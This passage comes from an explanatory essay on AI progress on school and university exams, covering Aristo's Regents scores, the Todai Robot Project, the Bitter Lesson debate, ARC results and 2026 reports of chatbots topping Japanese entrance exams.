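Davis had warned in 2014 that the Regents exam uses very similar questions from year to year, so a system trained on some years and tested on others would probably score unrealistically high. AI2 put each exam entirely in either the training set or the test set, but examiners could still reuse ideas from one exam to the next. The check on the 2017–2019 exams doesn't remove this advantage, because the same state wrote those too. It shows that AI2 had not tuned Aristo to its own test questions, and that the system could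 handle the next few years of the same exam. Pupils who practise on past papers benefit from the repetition in the same way.

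## How fast was the progress, and who saw it coming?

Aristo's score on New York's 8th-grade science exam rose from 36.4% in 2014 to 91.6% in 2019. Nearly three quarters of the rise came in two jumps, one at the beginning and one at the end. The scores come from Clark and colleagues' 2019 overview and cover only non-diagram multiple-choice questions from held-out exams.

| Approximate year | Aristo's score, 8th-grade Regents | Change in points |
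|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.4% | |
| 2015 | 58.1% | +21.7 |
| 2016 | 63.1% | +5.0 |
| 2017 | 72.2% | +9.1 |
| 2018 | 73.1% | +0.9 |
| 2019 | 91.6% | +18.5 |

Labels along the line show the methods of each period: first text search, then word statistics, then reasoning with tables and fact triples, and finally large language models.

The years are approximate. In September 2015, MIT Technology Review reported that Aristo scored 63% on 8th-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams, so the third score on the chart probably dates from that year. The questions may also have changed, because AI2 tested its solvers on 144 questions from this exam in one 2018 paper and on 119 in 2019.

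The first jump in scores is weak evidence about methods, because the 2014 system was only 11 points above guessing and text search could do far better. AI2's IR solver alone scored 66.6% in 2019, more than the whole of Aristo had scored in 2015. A larger corpus and better queries probably account for most of the difference.

In the year before the last jump, Aristo's score had risen by about one question. If the test had 119 questions throughout, Aristo went from 32 mistakes in 2018 to 10 in 2019.

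### Was it 60% to 90% in three years?

Clark and colleagues wrote that accuracy rose from roughly 60% to over 90% in three years. GeekWire reported the same rise when AI2 announced the result in September 2019. The starting figure usually cited is the Kaggle winner's 59.3%, which comes from different and probably harder questions. But Aristo itself scored near 60% at about that time, so the reported rise is roughly right for one system on one exam.

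It is a poor measure of what the language models added, because AI2 had already improved Aristo by other means before they arrived. How much the error rate fell depends on the starting point:

| Before | After | Questions | Error rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, 2016 | Aristo, 2019 | 2,583 contest questions before, 119 Regents questions after (both 8th grade) | 40.7% to 8.4% | 4.8-fold |
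| Aristo, about 2015 | Aristo, 2019 | 8th-grade Regents | 36.9% to 8.4% | 4.4-fold |
| PMI, run in 2019 | Aristo, 2019 | The same 119 8th-grade Regents questions | 30.9% to 8.4% | 3.7-fold |
| Aristo, about 2018 | Aristo, 2019 | 8th-grade Regents | 26.9% to 8.4% | 3.2-fold |
| PMI, run in 2019 | Aristo, 2019 | 3,320 ARC test questions from outside New York's exams, grades 3–9 | 49% to 21% | 2.3-fold |

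PMI was the best older solver on the 8th-grade exam. Comparing it with the full system on the same 119 questions is the cleanest test of the new methods there.

The figures for questions from outside New York are calculated from scores that Clark and colleagues published. ARC's 3,548 test questions include the 228 test questions from the 4th- and 8th-grade Regents exams. Of the other 3,320, Aristo answered about 2,614 correctly, or 79%. PMI answered about 51% correctly, counting all the Challenge questions as wrong because AI2 chose them from questions that PMI got wrong.

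On these questions the error rate fell by a little more than half, much less than on the Regents exam. They are a better guide to how Aristo would have done in the 2016 contest, because 43% of ARC came from the contest's collection. ARC also covers younger grades, so the match is rough, but a score around 80% seems more likely than one above 90%.

Aristo's 91.6% is somewhat uncertain because it comes from 119 Regents questions. With 109 right answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 95%. PMI's interval on the same questions runs from about 60% to 77%, so chance can't explain the gap between them. But chance could explain why Aristo scored above 90% rather than below it. With two more mistakes it would have scored 89.9%, the same as on the 4th-grade exam. Its similar score on the 2017–2019 exams makes a true rate of around 90% more plausible, though that check used few questions.

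### What people expected

After the contest ended in February 2016, Vice's *Why AI Can Still Hardly Pass an Eighth Grade Science Test* reported that robots seemed unlikely to graduate from junior high any time soon. The contest's winners thought that scoring 80% or more would take deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge. Neither forecast had a date, so it is hard to judge either right or wrong. If Aristo would have scored about 80% on the contest's questions three and a half years later, it had only just reached the winners' threshold.

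The winners also expected programs to need a new ability to reason about science, but AI2 succeeded by fine-tuning general language networks. If those networks do reason in their own way, the winners were arguably right.

In 2015 Clark invited people who believed in corpus statistics and deep learning to prove that these were enough. He doubted that they were, and complained in the same paper that the success of data-driven methods had sometimes distracted researchers from work on deeper understanding. Four years later his own team supplied much of that proof, at least for multiple-choice questions without diagrams. His forecast was wrong, but unlike the other forecasters, he had named the alternative in advance and proposed a test that could decide the matter.

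Etzioni told GeekWire in 2019 that "even a year ago, no one would have anticipated such rapid progress" on the 8th- and 12th-grade questions. Exam scores from the time support his claim. Aristo gained 15 points between 2015 and 2018, or five a year. At that rate, it would have reached 78% in 2019 and 90% around 2022. In September 2018, the leading program on ARC's Challenge set still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong.

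Outside the exams, ELMo, which AI2 had helped to build, had already cut errors on several unrelated language tasks in early 2018, and GPT and BERT came out later that year. Someone who had followed those results and considered what they meant for science exams could have expected a large gain, though hardly one as large as the actual gain. Etzioni's "no one" is therefore too strong, although the people who worked on exams mostly paid attention to exam results.

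### Japan's exam robot

The most ambitious exam project of the period was the Todai Robot Project, which the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo began in 2011. "Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo's Japanese name. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gave the project's targets as a high score on the National Center Test, Japan's common admissions exam, by 2016, and a pass in the university's own entrance exam in 2021.

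By November 2016 the project's results were uneven. Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, announced a deviation value of 76.2 in mathematics on a mock University of Tokyo exam and 59.0 in physics on a mock Center Test. Deviation values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so 76.2 would place a pupil in about the top 0.5 per cent and 59.0 in the top fifth. Clark and colleagues noted that in some parts of the project, people had modified or annotated the questions before the programs received them, which AI2 did not allow.

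That same month, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the team was giving up the attempt to get into the university. The overall test results had barely changed since the year before. Noriko Arai, who directed the project, explained that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The researchers planned instead to study the academic skills that written answers require.

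Work on single subjects continued. In November 2019, two months after AI2's announcement, a system from a team led by the telecoms company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of that year's Center Test, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. The team started from XLNet, another pretrained language model, which scored 154 with straightforward fine-tuning. The team's own methods added the other 31 points.

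Some of those methods gave the network more training examples. One type of question asks pupils to find the sentence that doesn't belong in a passage. It was new, so there were few examples to train on, and the network got only 6 of 15 right on papers from 2017 to 2019. The team then generated large numbers of practice questions automatically by reordering sentences in ordinary texts, and the network got all 15 right. For questions on pronunciation and stress, the team used pronouncing dictionaries instead of deep learning.

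Arai's 2016 diagnosis fairly described the programs of the time but was a bad guide to the next three years, at least in English, where a general language network scored 77% before the team added anything of its own.

### Built-in knowledge against computation

Six months before AI2's announcement, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) had offered a general explanation for such surprises. Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. That helps at first. But over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, computation becomes far cheaper, the built-in knowledge stops helping, and a general method that can use the extra computation overtakes it.

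Sutton took the examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The programs that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Massive search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play.

Aristo's scores look like another case of Sutton's lesson. Tables and fact triples took the score from about 63% to 73%, it levelled off, and then pretrained networks added 18 points in a year. More text doesn't explain that jump, though popular versions of the lesson often credit it. PMI took its word counts from more text than either BERT or RoBERTa trained on, and both beat it easily. Training the networks took vastly more computation per sentence, because they learned to predict its words instead of only counting them. This supports Sutton's emphasis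 on learning and computation more than the idea that Aristo simply needed more text.

The chart also doesn't cleanly compare human knowledge with general methods, because word counting was a general method too. On the 8th-grade exam, it scored higher than TupleInf, which reasoned over fact triples, but both scored far below the language models.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that machine learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. Image-recognition networks work well because people designed them to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network's structure, training procedure and data, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. He added that the cost of training was putting such research beyond individuals and even large university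 departments.

Aristo supports much of this. People wrote all the English exam questions, and AI2 chose to train its networks on them before science questions and to supply retrieved sentences with every question. But these choices contained no science. AI2's staff had used the New York syllabus to choose the columns of TableILP's tables, whereas nobody wrote facts about solstices or erosion into AristoRoBERTa. The work had moved from the content of the exam to the training of a general reading model, and that part of Sutton's argument seems to hold up against Brooks's reply.

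AI2 avoided the cost of pretraining by using networks that were already trained. But Brooks's worry still applies in another form, because a laboratory that borrows its main component depends on what a few large companies choose to release.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a later post on ICLR Blogposts, argues that the comparison with chess and Go fails for language because a program can generate its own games, while people have to write text. Larger language models therefore depend on more human knowledge, and researchers have less control over it. The post also compares the current practice of choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing rules by hand. Sutton has partly moved towards this view, saying in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but are "also a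 way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

Project Halo paid specialists to encode a textbook in logic, and they completed a few dozen pages. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on books, encyclopedia articles and Web pages, whose writers had unintentionally supplied far more knowledge. Human knowledge was as necessary in 2019 as it had been in 2003, but nobody needed to translate it into logic anymore.

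The lesson may not hold equally in every field. The physicist Michael Nielsen collected replies from scientists who use machine learning. One of them, Kyle Cranmer, pointed to problems in particle physics that are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the theory. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought the lesson applied more in fields where domain knowledge is weak. Physicists can write a symmetry down exactly, but nobody has a comparable theory of which surfaces are good for roller skating, so one would expect built-in knowledge to lose in elementary science.

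### A narrow exam and borrowed networks

Davis would have concluded from the speed that the exam was never as hard for machines as it looked. In 2015 he told MIT Technology Review that a better test would ask when a cow that died yesterday would probably be alive again.

Clark's caveats in 2019 partly supported Davis. He told GeekWire that Aristo struggled with hypothetical situations, such as what would happen if you pulled the leaves off a plant. It could answer diagram questions about food chains but could not read a map or a bar chart. Diagrams had already been a weakness in September 2015, when Aristo scored about 75% on 4th-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams and, according to Etzioni, 45% on those with diagrams.

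All this limits what we can conclude from the 91.6%, but it does little to explain the jump from Aristo's 73.1% in 2018. The exam was just as narrow then, and the same networks also made large gains on ARC's Challenge set and on 12th-grade biology. The narrowness does help explain how Aristo could score so close to full marks while still having obvious gaps.

A simpler explanation for the timing is that the improvement came from outside the project. Google and Facebook had trained BERT and RoBERTa to predict words, not to pass science exams. GeekWire credited the rise to combining different problem-solving approaches, but AristoRoBERTa scored 88.2% on the 8th-grade questions without the other solvers. Within months, the Japanese team working on English exams was also using this kind of language model.

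Earlier systems had not shared their gains in this way. Clark told GeekWire that IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would probably struggle with science questions, while Aristo would struggle with the quiz's cryptic clues, so that "they'd each fail each other's test". Improvements to Watson did not help with school science. Once many tasks depended on the same few pretrained networks, a better network improved results on all of them at about the same time, and past scores on any one task became a poor basis for forecasting future ones. This explains why experts on the exams were surprised better than the other readings do. Sutton's argument explains why such networks had become possible.

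### What happened after 2019

In its newsletter of September 2019, AI2 (2019) called the result the conclusion of Aristo's work on school science exams, and said that the team would turn to machine reasoning. The scores on ARC's Challenge set kept rising. It has the advantage over the Regents exams of being large and having stayed the same since March 2018:

| Date | System | ARC Challenge test set, 1,172 questions |
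|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | DGEM, the best of AI2's first baselines | 27.1% |
| September 2018 | Network with better search queries | 36.6% |
| November 2018 | GPT, fine-tuned on English and science exams | 42.3% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on English and science exams | 53.7% |
| September 2019 | AristoRoBERTa | 64.6% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B, shown all the options together | 93% |

The best ARC score rose from about chance to nearly two thirds in eighteen months, and five years later it had little room left to improve. Part of the 2024 score may come from memorization, since newer models train on Web text that contains copies of ARC questions. Even so, ARC, which AI2 had built to be hard for its own solvers, no longer separated good systems from very good ones.

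Clark and colleagues wrote at the end of their 2019 overview that a machine with a real understanding of a textbook should be able to write short and long answers, explain them and discuss them with a user, design an experiment to test a hypothesis, and learn from an expert who corrects its mistakes. They thought these tasks were "still largely beyond the current technology", but added that solutions might arrive sooner than people expected.

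Written answers came first, and the University of Tokyo entrance exam, which the Todai robot project had given up on, is a good measure of them. In spring 2026 LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, gave ChatGPT that year's papers, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large preparatory school, marked the written answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 in science and 452 in humanities. The best human candidates scored 453 on the most competitive science track and 434 in humanities. In mathematics for science applicants, ChatGPT got all 120 marks, up from 38 a year earlier.

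Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that Google's model scored 496 in science, also well ahead of the best candidate. The result therefore did not depend on one company's system. The exams were new that spring, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores.

In 2026, ChatGPT got the highest marks on the entrance exams for both Tokyo and Kyoto universities, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. This was five years after the Todai project's target date and ten after the team had stopped trying. The progress was again sudden, as ChatGPT had failed in 2024. Arai had thought the difficulty lay in grasping meaning broadly, but the new systems are strongest in breadth. On the 2026 version of the common admissions test, ChatGPT got 97% over 15 subjects and full marks in nine, as reported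 in Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. Its worst subject was Japanese, at 90%.

AI systems can now also explain their answers. The University of Tokyo's mathematics paper asks for worked solutions, so full marks there mean that teachers accepted the written reasoning as well as the result. Current chatbots will discuss an answer for as long as a user likes. But a good written explanation isn't always a record of how the model reached its answer, as the work on models that answer ARC questions from the options alone showed.

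In *The Future of AI*, Etzioni (2015) forecast systems that would "suggest experiments which would otherwise be missed". In 2019 Clark still put help with scientific discovery in the longer term, after tutoring and background research for scientists. Researchers now use language models to propose experiments, but entrance exam marks are a poor guide to the quality of those proposals. A marker can check a written answer against a key, but finding out whether an experiment was worth doing usually requires running it.
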